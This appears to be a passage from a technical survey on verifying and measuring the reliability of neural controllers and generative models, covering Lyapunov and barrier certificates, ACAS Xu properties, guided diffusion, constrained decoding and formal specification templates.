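For the balancing machine, V = x² works. With k = 2, V changes at the rate 2x(d − x), which is negative whenever |x| is above 0.5. Tilts larger than 0.5 therefore shrink, but the disturbance can keep the machine moving between −0.5 and 0.5 forever. With k = 1.5, the disturbance can push the machine almost to the edge of the safe set and hold it there. Both controllers are safe, but only the first ensures that the machine returns towards upright.

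A barrier function h drops the requirement to approach a target. It is positive inside the set, zero at the edge and negative outside, and it must not fall when it is at zero. For the car, h could be the distance to the wall minus v²/16. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, describe such functions as separating all unsafe states from all reachable ones. Li and colleagues' version applies throughout the set:

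dh/dt ≥ −αh, for some α > 0.

This lets the system drift towards the edge, but more slowly the closer it gets. In the balancing example with k = 1.5, h = 1 − x² satisfies the condition for α = 0.5.

Engineers often want assurance both that a system avoids unsafe states and that it settles at its target. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025) uses a single function to certify both, with limits on the controller's output.

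### Finding a function and proving that it works

There is no general method for finding a Lyapunov function. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system with two equations, dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂. The system always settles at zero, but no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it over the whole space.

Many researchers now train a second neural network to act as V. They first train it on sampled states. Because it may still violate the conditions at states between the samples, a verification program then searches for violations. The researchers add any it finds to the training data and repeat the process until the program can prove that none remain.

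Yarbrough and colleagues' program relies on the fact that a network built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, divides the state space into regions and is linear within each. The lowest value of V in a region is at a corner, so if V is positive at every corner, it is positive throughout the region. For the downhill condition, the program calculates a guaranteed limit on how fast V can change within the region. If the limit is too loose to show whether the condition holds, the program cuts the region into smaller pieces and tries again, a method called branch and bound. One early candidate for the two-equation system had sixteen regions, ten of which contained violations. A later network with 73 regions passed, and the whole process took eight seconds.

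If the search finds no suitable V, the controller may still be safe. A Lyapunov function is sufficient to prove stability, but the search may have missed one by trying the wrong functions.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

The oldest benchmark in neural network verification concerns a controller, but the properties it tests are much weaker than forward invariance. The controller is a neural version of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. A network receives five measurements, such as the distance to an intruding aircraft, the angles between the two aircraft and their speeds. It chooses one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

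*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) reports that the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote nine properties for the benchmark. Property 3 requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Formally, the property gives a range for each of the five inputs and a constraint on the output.

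Katz and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark in 2017, proved that Property 3 holds for every network they tested it on and found counterexamples to some of the other properties. The networks are small by current standards, with six layers of 50 units. Yarbrough and colleagues' program lists all 39,835 linear regions of one of them in eight seconds.

A proof of Property 3 covers every combination of measurements in the stated ranges, which testing could not do. But it doesn't show that the aircraft stay apart, because the property constrains each answer separately and doesn't model how either aircraft moves. A network that always advised a weak left turn would satisfy Property 3, even when a left turn leads straight into the intruder. So would one that alternated between left and right every second, leaving the aircraft on roughly its original course.

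To prove that the two aircraft stay separated, someone would have to add the dynamics of both aircraft, the delay before a turn begins and limits on what the intruder may do, then show that the closed loop never brings the aircraft too close together. Cordeiro and colleagues note that neural networks usually sit inside larger systems with their own specifications, and that programming tools for verifying the combination are at an early stage.

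### How far current proofs reach

Recent work certifies closed loops, though mostly for small systems in simulation. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train the controller and V together and include disturbances in the proof. They limit the networks' Lipschitz constants, as some designers of certified classifiers do, to make it easier to calculate how much V can change within a region. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, leave out disturbances and aim for larger regions of attraction.

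| System | State dimensions | What the proof shows | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing on its end | 2 | Stays in a region filling about 75% of the tested box and settles near upright | Under 1 second | Wei and colleagues |
| Pole on a moving cart | 4 | The same, for about 5% of the box | 13 to 78 seconds | Wei and colleagues |
| Pole on a moving cart | 4 | Settles near upright from a region 330 times as large as the best earlier method's | 21 hours | Li and colleagues (2025) |
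| Two-joint robot arm | 4 | V falls throughout the tested box, apart from a tiny area around the target | 53 minutes | Yarbrough and colleagues |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | Stays in a region and settles near a hover | 8 minutes | Wei and colleagues |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | Stays in a region, with no proof that it settles | 58 hours | Li and colleagues (2025) |
| Four-joint robot arm | 8 | Stays in a region and settles near its target | 9.5 hours | Wei and colleagues |

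The times are only roughly comparable, because the groups used different computers and Wei and colleagues' figures are for the slowest of their three checks.

The drop from 75% to 5% in the first two rows is partly an effect of dimension. A region half as wide as the box in every direction fills a quarter of it in two dimensions but only a sixteenth in four. By average width, the proven region shrinks from about 87% of the box to 48%. With a standard method from classical control, which Wei and colleagues use for comparison, the corresponding regions filled 23% and 0.19% of the box.

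For the two-joint arm, V falls everywhere in the box, but an arm that starts near a corner may swing out of the box, where the proof no longer applies. Only an arm that starts inside the largest level set of V that fits in the box is certain to stay in the box.

For the six-dimensional drone, Li and colleagues checked the downhill condition only in a very thin shell around the edge of the region. This is the same edge check as in the balancing example, and it proves that the drone stays inside the region. Even this check took more than two days of computing.

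Branch and bound accounts for much of the computation. Halving a box along each side produces four smaller boxes in two dimensions and 256 in eight, and the program may have to repeat this many times. Wei and colleagues call scaling to very high-dimensional systems "a fundamental challenge". Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking a ReLU network as a Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so a single bad state is enough to refute a wrong candidate, but no known method quickly confirms every correct one.

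The difficulty of verification depends on more than the number of dimensions. Yarbrough and colleagues certified a ten-dimensional epidemic model in 77 seconds, far less time than the four-dimensional arm took, but the epidemic model has no neural controller and much simpler equations. Verification programs can handle image classifiers with 3,072 inputs, partly because they examine only a tiny neighbourhood of one picture at a time, whereas a controller's proof has to cover a whole region of states.

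Researchers can also make controllers easier to certify by keeping the network small. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) uses a network with two layers of eight units to fly a drone with a six-dimensional state. Another way is to include the verifier's own bounds in the training objective. In the tutorial by Li and colleagues, this cut the time needed to verify a drone controller to a fifth. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) is among the papers that leave higher dimensions to future work.

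### What the proofs assume

All of these proofs are about equations, which may not match the machine. Suppose an engineer proves the balancing machine safe with k = 1.5, but its tilt grows at the rate 1.2x instead of the assumed x. At the edge, the worst rate is 1.2 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0.2, so the machine can fall even though the proof contains no mistake. The engineer could have allowed for this by counting the possible model error as part of the disturbance, which would have required a larger k.

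Some proofs replace even the physical equations with a learned approximation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a task in which competitors certify a controller for a drone whose dynamics are modeled by a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations. A successful proof applies to this approximation, and carries over to the drone only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

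The limits on the disturbance can be very tight. For the six-dimensional drone, Wei and colleagues allow the wind to accelerate it by at most 0.003 metres per second squared, about a three-thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity. For the eight-dimensional arm, the disturbance is a force of at most 0.025 newtons, roughly the weight of a small coin. Both results prove robust forward invariance, but an ordinary outdoor gust would exceed the drone's limit many times over. If the disturbance has no upper limit, as with noise drawn from a bell curve, the system will usually leave the set eventually, even with a good controller. An engineer can then give only a probability that it stays inside for a stated period, which is the classical definition of reliability.

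The proofs also assume that the controller reads the state correctly, although a real machine has to estimate it from imperfect sensors.

A controller can also work from a larger region of starting states than its proof covers. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a controller that holds an iron ball in the air with a magnet, and its calculations indicate that the controller also works from states outside the proven region.

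### Controllers without a proof

For larger systems, researchers rely on tests. Li and colleagues (2025) also trained a controller for a drone that flies in three dimensions and has a twelve-dimensional state, but they couldn't certify it. They simulated more than a million flights from random starting states in their estimated region of attraction, and all of them settled at the target. If the starting states were independent, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million such flights would fail.

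Random tests of the same drone produced a million successful flights but did not reveal the states at which V failed to fall as required. A search by projected gradient descent, the method that attackers use against classifiers, found them. These states rule out a proof with that V, but they do not necessarily lead to crashes, since the fault may lie in V and not in the controller. The simulations also included no wind.

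In *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019) tested a simpler controller in more varied conditions. Their simulated robot had 100 seconds to reach a goal up to 50 inches away while an obstacle crossed its path. They trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts the parameters to collect more reward, and gave it 30 points for reaching the goal and −50 for a collision. They then ran 100,000 scenarios, randomly varying the goal and the obstacle's speed and starting time. The robot succeeded in 90.35% of them, failed without causing harm in 4.18% and hit the obstacle in 5.47%.

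Every collision occurred in a scenario with a goal at least 38.47 inches away. Such goals made up about 23% of the tests, so the robot collided in roughly a quarter of them. In a workshop where all goals are within 30 inches, a robot using the same network might never hit anything. O'Brien and colleagues use this kind of pattern to predict performance in new conditions, weighting the test results by how often each kind of scenario will occur (the operational profile). Their prediction depends on that profile, whereas a proof of forward invariance holds however often each permitted disturbance occurs.

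### A robot that never moves

In O'Brien and colleagues' simulation, the obstacle passes 25 inches from the robot's base. A robot that stayed at its starting position would never hit the obstacle, but it would almost never reach a goal. By Huang's definition, that robot would be perfectly reliable, while the trained network would be less reliable because it hit the obstacle in over 5% of scenarios.

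This objection applies to the many machines that have a safe resting state, including cars, factory robots and surgical robots, because a controller can keep them safe by doing nothing. It doesn't apply to machines that have to keep moving or balancing to stay safe. A drone that switches off its motors falls, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air to let another pass. For a Segway, staying upright is both the safety requirement and a large part of the job.

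A definition of reliability for these machines has to include the task. O'Brien and colleagues define dependability as the probability of completing the task without causing harm, and they report harmless and harmful failures separately. This is more informative than a single failure rate, because a user may accept many harmless failures to avoid one collision. A definition could also require both a proof that the robot never hits anything and a measured success rate for the task.

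A proof that uses a Lyapunov function can cover part of the task, because the function shows that the system approaches a target. That is suitable for a drone that has to hover, but it isn't enough for a task with a deadline. O'Brien and colleagues' robot usually waits for the obstacle to pass before it moves forward. It failed without a collision only when the obstacle was moving at 0.8 inches a second or less, because waiting left too little time to reach the goal. Without a time limit, the same behaviour could have counted as a success.

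## When is a generative model reliable?

Huang's definition for generative models requires the output to be consistent with the rules that guide the generation. Write c(x) = 1 if an output x obeys the rule and c(x) = 0 if it doesn't. Rule compliance is then

P( c(X) = 1 ),

the probability that a newly generated output X obeys the rule. Because the model's output is random, this probability is meaningful even for a single request.

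The formula doesn't specify who works out c(x) or what other properties the output should have. For example, a model could satisfy the formula perfectly by answering every request for a sonnet with the same correct sonnet.

### Who checks the rule?

A short program can check some rules. It can parse code to find syntax errors, count the notes in a bar, or add up the weight of a molecule. Such a check takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and can run on every output.

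Other rules need a judge. Nobody has a formula for a polite tone, and a company's refund policy may depend on whether a customer's reason was "exceptional". The judge can be a person or another language model, and either can be wrong.

A third kind of rule is set by the prompt, such as a request for a picture of a red cube to the left of a blue ball. Each request sets a new rule, so nobody has written a checker in advance. A tester could use a vision network to find the two objects and compare their positions, but the network's mistakes would count as the image generator's. The tester would also have to decide whether a cube in front of the ball and slightly to one side is "left" of it.

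### Hard rules and soft rules

A hard rule has to hold with probability one, in the definition that Guo, Tang and Xu (2026) use in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*. If p(x) is the probability that the model produces x without any rule, the natural target under a hard rule is

p(x | c) ∝ p(x) · c(x).

This removes the invalid outputs and keeps the relative frequencies of the valid ones.

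A soft rule only makes violations less likely. It uses a loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the request y:

p(x | y) ∝ p(x) · exp(−loss(x)).

If a composer asks for 40 notes and the loss is the number of notes above or below that target, a piece with 43 notes gets a weight of e⁻³, or about 5% of the weight of an equally probable piece with exactly 40.

Even a perfect sampler for this formula will sometimes produce pieces that break the rule. Suppose that 10% of a model's unguided pieces have the right number of notes and the other 90% are all off by three. The two groups have weights of 0.1 and 0.9 × e⁻³ ≈ 0.045, so 31% of the guided pieces still have the wrong number. Doubling the loss reduces this to about 2%, and no finite multiple reduces it to zero.

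### Guiding a piano piece without a gradient

In *Symbolic Music Generation with Non-Differentiable Rule Guided Diffusion*, Huang et al. (2024) trained a diffusion model on roughly a thousand hours of piano music, then steered it with rules that were not used in training. The model produces a grid with a row for each pitch and a column for each hundredth of a second, and each cell gives the volume of a note. To save computation, the diffusion runs on a compressed version of the grid, which another network turns back into notes.

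During training, a program mixes noise into real pieces,

x_t = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · noise,

where x₀ is the original and a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over 1,000 steps. The network learns to estimate the noise in x_t. To compose, the program starts with pure noise and works backwards. At each step it uses the network's estimate to remove a little noise, then adds a smaller amount of fresh random noise. The same draft can therefore lead to many different next drafts. Solving the formula for x₀ also gives a prediction of the finished piece at any step. Early on, this prediction is a blurred average of all the pieces the draft could still become.

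Most guidance methods compute the gradient of the loss to find which change to the draft would reduce it. This fails for note density, one of the rules in the experiment, which counts the notes whose volume is above a small threshold. A small change in volume, such as from 0.30 to 0.31, rarely changes the count, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which change would help. The chord progression rule calls an outside program that can't be differentiated.

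Stochastic Control Guidance (SCG), the method that Huang and colleagues introduced, replaces the gradient with trial and error. At each guided step:

1. The diffusion model computes the average next draft, and SCG adds 16 different samples of random noise to it, which gives 16 candidates.
2. The network estimates the noise in each candidate, and the formula turns the estimate into a predicted finished piece.
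3. The rule program computes the loss of each predicted piece.
4. SCG keeps the candidate with the lowest loss and discards the other fifteen.

SCG can use any rule that someone can program, even if the code is secret, because it needs only the number that the program returns. Its name comes from control theory, which gives a formula for the ideal steering at each step. The formula averages over complete runs, but SCG replaces this average with a one-step prediction and keeps the best candidate. Huang lists the size of the resulting error as an open question. Always keeping the best candidate also steers more strongly than the formula would, because it corresponds to multiplying the loss by a very large number.

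### What the candidates cost

To test SCG, Huang and colleagues (2024) extracted the note densities, chords and pitch distributions of 200 real pieces and asked the model to match them in new pieces. They compared SCG with other methods, including classifier guidance, which trains a separate network to predict from a noisy draft whether the result will fit the rule, and then follows that network's gradient. The table gives their results for note density. The quality score compares generated and real music on seven features, such as pitch range, with higher scores being better. The times are for a batch of four ten-second excerpts.

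| Method | Candidates per step | Note-density loss | Quality score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 2.486 | 0.918 | 25 |
| Classifier guidance | 1 | 0.698 | 0.914 | 48 |
| SCG | 4 | 0.318 | 0.895 | 278 |
| SCG | 8 | 0.214 | 0.877 | 532 |
| SCG | 16 | 0.131 | 0.880 | 1,243 |
| SCG with classifier guidance | 4 | 0.151 | 0.906 | 302 |
| SCG with classifier guidance | 16 | 0.064 | 0.899 | 1,254 |

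With 16 candidates, SCG has less than a fifth of the loss of classifier guidance, but it takes 26 times as long and scores slightly worse on quality. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower quality to over-optimising one feature, since a piece can have exactly the right number of notes at random pitches. The size of the drop in quality depends on the reference pieces. The scores in the table use the whole collection as the reference. When the reference includes only real pieces with a similar note density, SCG with four candidates scores 0.873 and classifier guidance scores 0.861.

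The time SCG takes depends partly on its settings. With a faster sampler that takes 25 steps instead of 1,000, SCG needed 41 seconds, less than classifier guidance, and still reached a lower loss (0.428), though with a quality score of 0.859. The loss also depends on which steps SCG guides. By default, it skips the first 250, because the predicted pieces are then nearly empty and all candidates have almost the same loss. Guiding only the next 350 steps gave a loss of 0.458, compared with 1.297 for guiding only the last 400, when most of the piece was already settled.

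Some pieces can violate the target even when the average loss is low. The standard deviation of the note-density loss was 0.325, more than twice its average, so some pieces must have missed the target by a wide margin. SCG reduced the chord loss, which is roughly the share of wrong chords, from 0.831 to 0.273, but more than a quarter of the chords were still wrong.

Following several rules at once is harder. When SCG had to follow all three rules, the note-density loss rose from 0.131 to 0.466 and the chord loss from 0.273 to 0.446. Adding classifier guidance brought both almost back to their single-rule levels. *Training-Free Guidance Beyond Differentiability* (2025) replaces the step-by-step choice with a tree search. In the same set-up, its method matched or beat SCG on note density and chords.

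### From a lower loss to a guarantee

Huang states in the thesis that current guidance methods, including SCG, have no mechanism to guarantee that the output meets the requirements, and names medical imaging as a field where such a guarantee matters. Huang considers resampling at each step until the draft passes, but rejects this because it would take too much computation.

If a program can check the finished output, a simpler way to guarantee that it follows the rule is to generate outputs until one passes and deliver that one. Statisticians call this rejection sampling, and it gives exactly the hard-rule distribution p(x | c). The drawback is the wait, since a rule that the model satisfies with probability ρ needs 1/ρ attempts on average, as Guo and colleagues point out. If ρ is zero, the system never breaks the rule, but only because it never delivers anything, like the robot that stays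 at its starting position.

Much of the recent work therefore tries to raise ρ. Suppose h(x_t) is the probability that a noisy draft x_t will become a valid output. Guo and colleagues show that pushing x_t in the direction that increases log h fastest turns the original model into a sampler for p(x | c). The result is exact only if both h and the diffusion model are exact. In practice a network has to learn h, and their bound on the total error gets worse as the rule gets harder to satisfy by chance.

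Jaiswal and Farooque (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, learn h using only pass or fail labels on finished examples. They add noise to these examples and train a small network to predict the label from the noisy version. For small images that had to be extremely red, the unguided model passed 1.7% of the time, so rejection sampling needed about 59 images for each success. With guidance, 95.5% to 99.0% passed, and each success took less than a fiftieth of the time. The results were weaker with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, where guidance raised compliance with a greyscale rule from 7.2% to 60.0%. A method that selects among candidates, as SCG does, reached only 9.0% with 16 times the computation. On handwritten digits, though, keeping the best candidate gave 100% compliance, compared with 95.1% for the learned h.

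Other methods aim to make every output obey the rule. One group projects the draft onto the set of valid outputs, moving it to the nearest point that obeys the rule. *Integration Matters* (2026) argues that repeatedly projecting noisy drafts can distort the generation and requires the rule as an explicit formula. Many rules also make little sense for a noisy draft, so *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) projects the predicted clean result and then adds the noise back.

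In *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026) use barrier functions from control engineering to prove that outputs obey a given rule. They start with a version of the rule so loose that even the initial noise satisfies it, and tighten it to the real rule during generation. At each step, the program makes the smallest correction that keeps the draft within the current version of the rule. All outputs in their experiments obeyed the rule, including pictures of bedrooms that had to contain a given window at a given place.

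The proof has gaps that matter for the piano model. It requires the rule to have a useful gradient, which rules on note density and chord progressions don't have. The guarantee is exact only if the diffusion works directly on the output. If it works on a compressed version, decompression errors can break the rule. The program also enforces a linear approximation of the theorem's condition, with no bound on the accumulated error.

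For rules that a program can check, the practical approach is probably to guide the model and then discard any outputs that still fail. Jaiswal and Farooque's guidance raised the share of molecules that passed a filter for drug-like properties from 54.3% to 96.8%. Discarding the remaining 3.2% would ensure that every molecule kept passes the filter, and would require about one extra attempt for every thirty molecules.

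### Valid, but the wrong answer

Compliance rate alone doesn't measure reliability, because a model's outputs can become less varied as more of them comply. In the same molecule example, 98.0% of the generated molecules were unique without guidance. With guidance, 96.8% complied and 83.2% were unique, and with stronger guidance, 99.5% complied and 63.2% were unique. A chemist looking for new drug candidates might prefer the lower compliance rate. When the task was to generate images with many red pixels, one variant of classifier guidance reached 100% compliance by producing only a few types of picture, such as a red field with a small object in it.

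In language models, a method that guarantees compliance can cause worse distortion than a loss of variety. A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and gives a probability to every possible next token. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes constrained decoding, in which a checker rules out each token after which no valid completion exists. The program sets the probabilities of those tokens to zero, rescales the others to add up to one, and draws the next token. The finished text is certain to fit the grammar. The method works with any model that generates token by token, if the user can access the probabilities.

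Suppose a form accepts only "Greece" or "United Kingdom" as a country, and a language model fills it in for someone from London. Without this restriction, the model starts with "Gre" in 90% of drafts and with "Uni" in 10%. Of the drafts that start with "Gre", 99% continue to "Great Britain", which the form doesn't accept, and 1% to "Greece". Every draft that starts with "Uni" continues to "United Kingdom". So 0.9% of all drafts are "Greece" and 10% are "United Kingdom", which means "Greece" makes up 0.9/10.9, or about 8%, of the valid drafts.

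Constrained decoding outputs "Greece" 90% of the time. The checker allows "Gre" because a permitted answer can start that way, so "Gre" keeps its full probability. After "Gre", the only permitted completion is "Greece". Every output therefore satisfies the constraint, but 90% of the answers are wrong.

The correct calculation uses h again, this time for the probability that a text which starts in a given way will turn out valid. The probability of the next token should be

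(model's probability of the token) × h(text with the token) / h(text so far).

For "Gre" this is 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.109, which gives the correct 8%. Masking treats h as 1 wherever it is above zero, so a start that nearly always ends badly counts as much as one that always ends well. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) identifies the same cause, explaining that masking amplifies improbable outputs because it commits to a start even if the most probable continuations are errors.

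The effect occurs even with an ordinary grammar and an unbiased model. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits, where a string that starts with 0 may only continue with 0. There are 17 valid strings, 16 that start with 1 and the string 00000. If the model assigns every string the same probability, each valid one should come up with probability 1/17, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

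Park and colleagues coined the term grammar-aligned decoding for methods that aim at the correct distribution. Their own method approaches it gradually by learning from earlier samples which beginnings tend to fail. *AdapTrack* (2025) states the goal as preserving the ratios between the probabilities of valid texts, so that a text twice as probable as another under the original model remains twice as probable under the constraint. Meeting this condition exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical. Rejection sampling also meets it, but would need about nine drafts per answer in the country example and is unworkable for a rule that the model satisfies once in a million drafts.

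Whether the distortion matters depends on the use. A program that reads the form will accept either country, and masking does little harm when a rule leaves no choice of content, such as requiring a closing bracket. But there is evidence of harm in ordinary tasks. Grammars use units such as whole names and punctuation marks, which don't line up with a model's tokens, and *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that forcing a model to split text unnaturally can significantly lower accuracy. For code, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that constraints that match the target language help, and help a small model more than a large one.

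The ratio condition is a useful test because it separates what the rule requires from what its enforcement adds. The form required one of two names, but the choice of Greece came from the masking. The test is useful even though the original distribution p(x) doesn't have to be preserved. A model that puts 90% of its probability on unacceptable answers could benefit from more training, which might seem better than changing its decoding.

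### Can a model be both valid and broad?

A model that learned from examples may also never have been told the rule. Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied this case in 2024 with a simple game. An opponent picks a language, meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a known list of candidates numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and reveals its strings one after another. The generator wins if, from some point on, it produces only new strings that belong to the language. They proved that a generator can always win for any such list, even when it can never work out which language the opponent picked.

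To win, the generator may have to produce only strings that are sure to be valid. Suppose the strings are whole numbers, and the candidate languages are all whole numbers (positive and negative), all from −1 upwards, all from −2 upwards, and so on. If the lowest number seen so far is −5, a generator that only produces numbers above −5 will never be wrong. But if the true language is all whole numbers, this generator will always miss infinitely many valid ones. A generator that tries −6 covers more, but is wrong if the language stops at −5.

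Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas proved later in 2024 that this is a general problem. For most lists of candidate languages, a large class of generators, including those that predict one token at a time, can't both avoid invalid output and cover the whole language. The proof assumes the generator sees only valid examples. If it also sees invalid examples labelled as such, it can do both. In the number game, learning that −6 is invalid immediately resolves the ambiguity.

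These theorems assume unlimited data and an opponent who may present it in the worst order, so they don't predict how often a particular chatbot will be wrong. They do show that perfect validity and full breadth can conflict even when the training program has no fault. They also suggest that a user who wants both should give the model corrections as well as good examples.

### Instructions in ordinary language

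Most people give a language model its rules in the prompt. Tests of how well models follow such rules usually use instructions that a program can check. IFEval (Zhou et al., 2023) has about 500 prompts with 25 types of instruction, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, followed about 84% of the individual instructions, but it followed every instruction in only 77% of the prompts.

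The gap widens as the number of rules grows. If a model meets each of five rules 95% of the time and the failures are independent, it meets all five 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. If the failures always fall on different outputs, the figure is 75%, and if they always coincide, it is 95%. Jaiswal and Farooque found failures that were nearly independent. Under combined guidance, 96.3% of their molecules passed the property filter and 81.6% met a second rule by containing a ring. If the failures were independent, 78.6% would meet both rules, and the observed figure was 78.3%.

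Later models scored close to the maximum on IFEval, but these scores overstated how well they could follow instructions. In 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues released IFBench, which has 58 new types of checkable instruction. They found that most models had overfitted to the small set of instructions in existing tests and did much worse on unfamiliar ones. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) made small changes to the IFEval prompts, kept the requests similar, and counted a success only if a model passed all the variants. Scores fell, in the worst case by more than half. Users phrase the same request in many ways, so this stricter count is probably closer to what they would call reliability. The same is probably true of a count over repeated runs of the same prompt.

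Compliance with a policy is harder to test because a company's rules for its support agents need interpretation. In τ-bench, a 2024 test, an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. The test largely avoids the need for a judge by comparing the final state of the shop's database with the correct one. This makes the score objective, but an agent could still pass if it skipped a required identity check and then made the right refund.

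Testers increasingly use another language model to judge whether outputs follow rules about tone and similar qualities. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4's choices between two answers matched people's in over 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with one another. They also found that a model judge may choose differently when the order of the two answers is reversed.

Errors of this size distort the measurement of a reliable model. Suppose that a model obeys a rule in 95% of its outputs, and that the judge misclassifies 10% of the outputs that obey the rule and 10% of those that break it. The judge will pass 86% of the outputs (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1), and about two thirds of the violations it reports will be false alarms. A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the pass rate, since (0.86 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.95, but can't tell which verdicts were wrong.

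A faulty judge does more damage when it is used as a filter. Suppose only 1% of a model's drafts obey a rule, and the same judge, which misjudges 10% of both valid and invalid drafts, discards those it considers invalid. It passes 0.9% of all drafts correctly and 9.9% by mistake, so 92% of the delivered outputs break the rule. A program that checks the rule without error would let through only valid outputs.

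## Can the three meanings be written as one formal requirement?

Programs that verify neural networks can't work with phrases such as "stays safe" or "follows the rules". They need a requirement in a fixed form, and most of them use the same one. Cordeiro and colleagues write it as

for every x: if P(x), then Q(f(x)).

Here f is the network, P is a condition on its input and Q is a condition on its output. The verifier either finds a counterexample, meaning an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, or proves that none exists. If all three of Huang's definitions fit this template, they at least have a common form.

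### Filling in the template

The classifier fits this form directly. If a person has labelled the photograph x₀ "frog", P(x) is ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, and Q requires the score for "frog" to be higher than the other nine scores. This is local robustness with the added condition that the label is correct, so a network that answers "cat" to everything fails. A tester writes one such requirement for each test image, and robust accuracy is the share of these requirements that the network meets.

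For a controller, a condition on the network's output isn't enough. The ACAS Xu properties fit the template perfectly, yet a network can satisfy them and still steer one aircraft into another. Robust forward invariance is a condition on the closed loop:

for every starting state x(0) in S, every permitted disturbance and every time t ≥ 0: x(t) is in S.

The template includes neither the dynamics nor time. Cordeiro and colleagues note that verifying controllers requires differential equations as well as logic, and that a separate annual competition covers such problems.

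A Lyapunov function V removes time from the requirement, because engineers can check its condition one state at a time. They can then join the controller, the dynamics and V into one large network and use that network as f in the template. This f exists only for the proof, and the controller is one part of it. In the drone task described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, P restricts the state to a randomly chosen ring, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, and Q is the Lyapunov condition. A task on power grids also uses an extended network. VNN-LIB, the standard language for these requirements, had no sine or cosine, so the task's designers added a component to the network that computes how far each prediction violates the physical constraints.

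A generative model takes a prompt y and a random seed z, the noise from which it starts. Its requirement is usually

for every prompt y in a stated set: Pr( c(G(y, z)) = 1 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where G(y, z) is the output, c checks the rule, and Pr is the probability over seeds. The order of the two parts matters. A model that always fails on one prompt in a hundred succeeds 99% of the time overall, but it doesn't meet this requirement for δ = 0.01.

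The template can require success for every seed in a range, although it doesn't include probabilities. One of the competition's tasks does this for a network that generates camera images of a vehicle at a requested distance. The network's five inputs are the distance and the four random numbers that make up the seed. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the distance from the generated image. P keeps the five inputs within small ranges, and Q requires the estimate to be close to the requested distance.

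A proof then covers every seed in the range, but the range may contain few of the seeds that occur in use. If the four numbers were drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and P limited each of them to between −0.1 and 0.1, the proof would cover about one seed in 25,000. A picture also counts as correct whenever the discriminator accepts it, even if the discriminator is wrong.

| | Classifier | Controller | Generative model |
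|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | The image, within ε of a known one | The starting state and the disturbance | The random seed, and often the prompt |
| What must hold | The answer is the known image's label | The state is in the safe set | The output obeys the rule |
| For how long | One answer | All future time, or a stated period | One output |
| Who knows the right answer | Whoever labelled the known image | The engineer who chose the safe set | A program, a fallible judge or nobody, depending on the rule |
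| Usual requirement | Worst-case | Worst-case | Average-case |

Adams's complete reliability statement gives a function, conditions, a period and a probability. The template includes the function as Q and the conditions as P, but it lacks the period, which is needed for the controller, and the probability, which is needed for the generative model. With both added, the requirement is that Q holds until time t in at least a share 1 − δ of the cases that satisfy P. The worst-case requirement, that Q holds in every case that satisfies P, must remain a separate option, because even δ = 0 allows exceptions with probability zero, such as a single bad image among infinitely many.

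This formula covers all three settings, but it is essentially the engineering definition again, and it covers the lamp too.

### Requirements that compare two answers

Cordeiro and colleagues divide the properties that people verify into three families. Geometric properties, such as local robustness, depend only on distances between inputs. Domain-specific properties depend on what the inputs mean, as in the ACAS Xu rule about an intruder directly ahead. Hyperproperties relate several runs of the network and apply to all inputs, including those far from any known data.

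The standard example of a hyperproperty is global robustness:

for every x and x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then f(x) and f(x′) are the same label.

*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) explains that a single run can't reveal a violation at an arbitrary input, because we don't know the right answer there. A counterexample has to be a pair of nearby inputs that the network labels differently. Near a labelled photograph, one wrong answer is enough, since we know which answer to expect.

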